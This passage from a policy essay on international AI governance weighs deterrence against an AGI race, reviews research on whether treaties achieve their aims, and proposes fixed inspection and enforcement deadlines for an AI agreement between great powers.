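*Against racing to AGI* still favors mutual deterrence over a race, because deterrence would slow both sides down. Both options are bad, but that ranking seems right. Deterrence also gives the United States and China a reason to accept inspections, since a country that can show it isn't seeking dominance is less likely to be attacked by mistake.

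### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Individual cases can't show how often treaties work. The broadest attempt to find out is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records over ten years. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

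Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help. Poirier and Hoffman are more cautious in their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, writing that enforcement mechanisms "could" make treaties in other fields more effective.

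This is a good reason to be suspicious of an AI treaty that contains only promises. But it is weaker evidence for tough penalties than it looks:

- The world has more than 250,000 treaties, so there was less than one study for every thousand. Researchers also tend to study what they can count, and trade is much easier to count than a war that did not happen.
- Governments choose which treaties to join. Those that accept enforcement may be the ones that already meant to comply, and statistics can only partly correct for this.
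- Enforcement covered more than punishment. The research plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" along with fines and legal penalties.

The finding on security treaties is also weak evidence about extreme risks. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented a single nuclear war, it was worth having, but researchers could not observe that. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that successful treaties work more by changing norms and habits than through long legal processes. An inspectorate that publishes what it finds could encourage such changes even without the power to punish anyone.

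### When the accused is a great power

An international institution cannot easily punish its strongest members, and no voting rule or legal route changes that. These members can veto UN sanctions, absorb most other penalties and retaliate against whoever imposes them. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia, and more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. This was a large response by diplomatic standards, but it did not make Russia admit anything.

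Some agreements have survived violations because each side still wanted them and learned of the cheating before it became dangerous. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down.

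Help can also work better than punishment. In 1995 Russia warned the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the deadline for ending production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The other members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and made financial help depend on regular progress reports. Foreign donors helped pay to close the plants, and production ended in 2000.

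These cases took five or six years to resolve, which was tolerable because neither violation gave anyone a decisive advantage, but an AI violation might. The 29,000-chip training run described earlier would take 100 days, so a warning after 30 days would leave others 70 days to respond, while a warning after 100 would come too late. Faster detection is therefore probably more valuable than heavier penalties in an AI agreement between great powers.

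The IAEA board's 15-month delay over Iran would have left time for four such runs, one after another. The institution in the Call needs fixed deadlines instead:

1. **Day 0.** Staff put their questions to the government privately and require it to preserve all relevant records. The 24-hour deadline for warning countries in danger still applies.
2. **Day 3.** The government must answer. If it doesn't, or if the answer is unconvincing, inspectors can demand access.
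3. **Day 30.** Staff send every member one of three findings: the state complied, it did not, or they could not verify that it did. No vote can delay this.
4. **Day 31.** Unless the state complied, the institution stops vouching for safety tests done there. Members would no longer have to accept those tests for products they buy.
5. **Day 60.** Members vote on sanctions, without the accused state. Any sanctions end once staff confirm that the state has corrected the problem.

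The accused should be able to appeal to independent experts, but the appeal should not pause inspections. The institution should also keep sending safety warnings to a violator, because an uninformed government could put everyone at risk. If a state leaves the treaty during a case, its duty to preserve records and admit inspectors should last another year. North Korea might have ignored such a clause, but it could not have claimed a legal right to do so.

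If the accused is the United States or China, the last step will probably fail. The other country could respond by relaxing its own limits, as rivals often do when an arms agreement breaks down. That threat discourages cheating, but carrying it out would restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The two governments should therefore agree on smaller responses first, such as extra inspections, a temporary halt at the suspected site, and a meeting between their leaders within a week.
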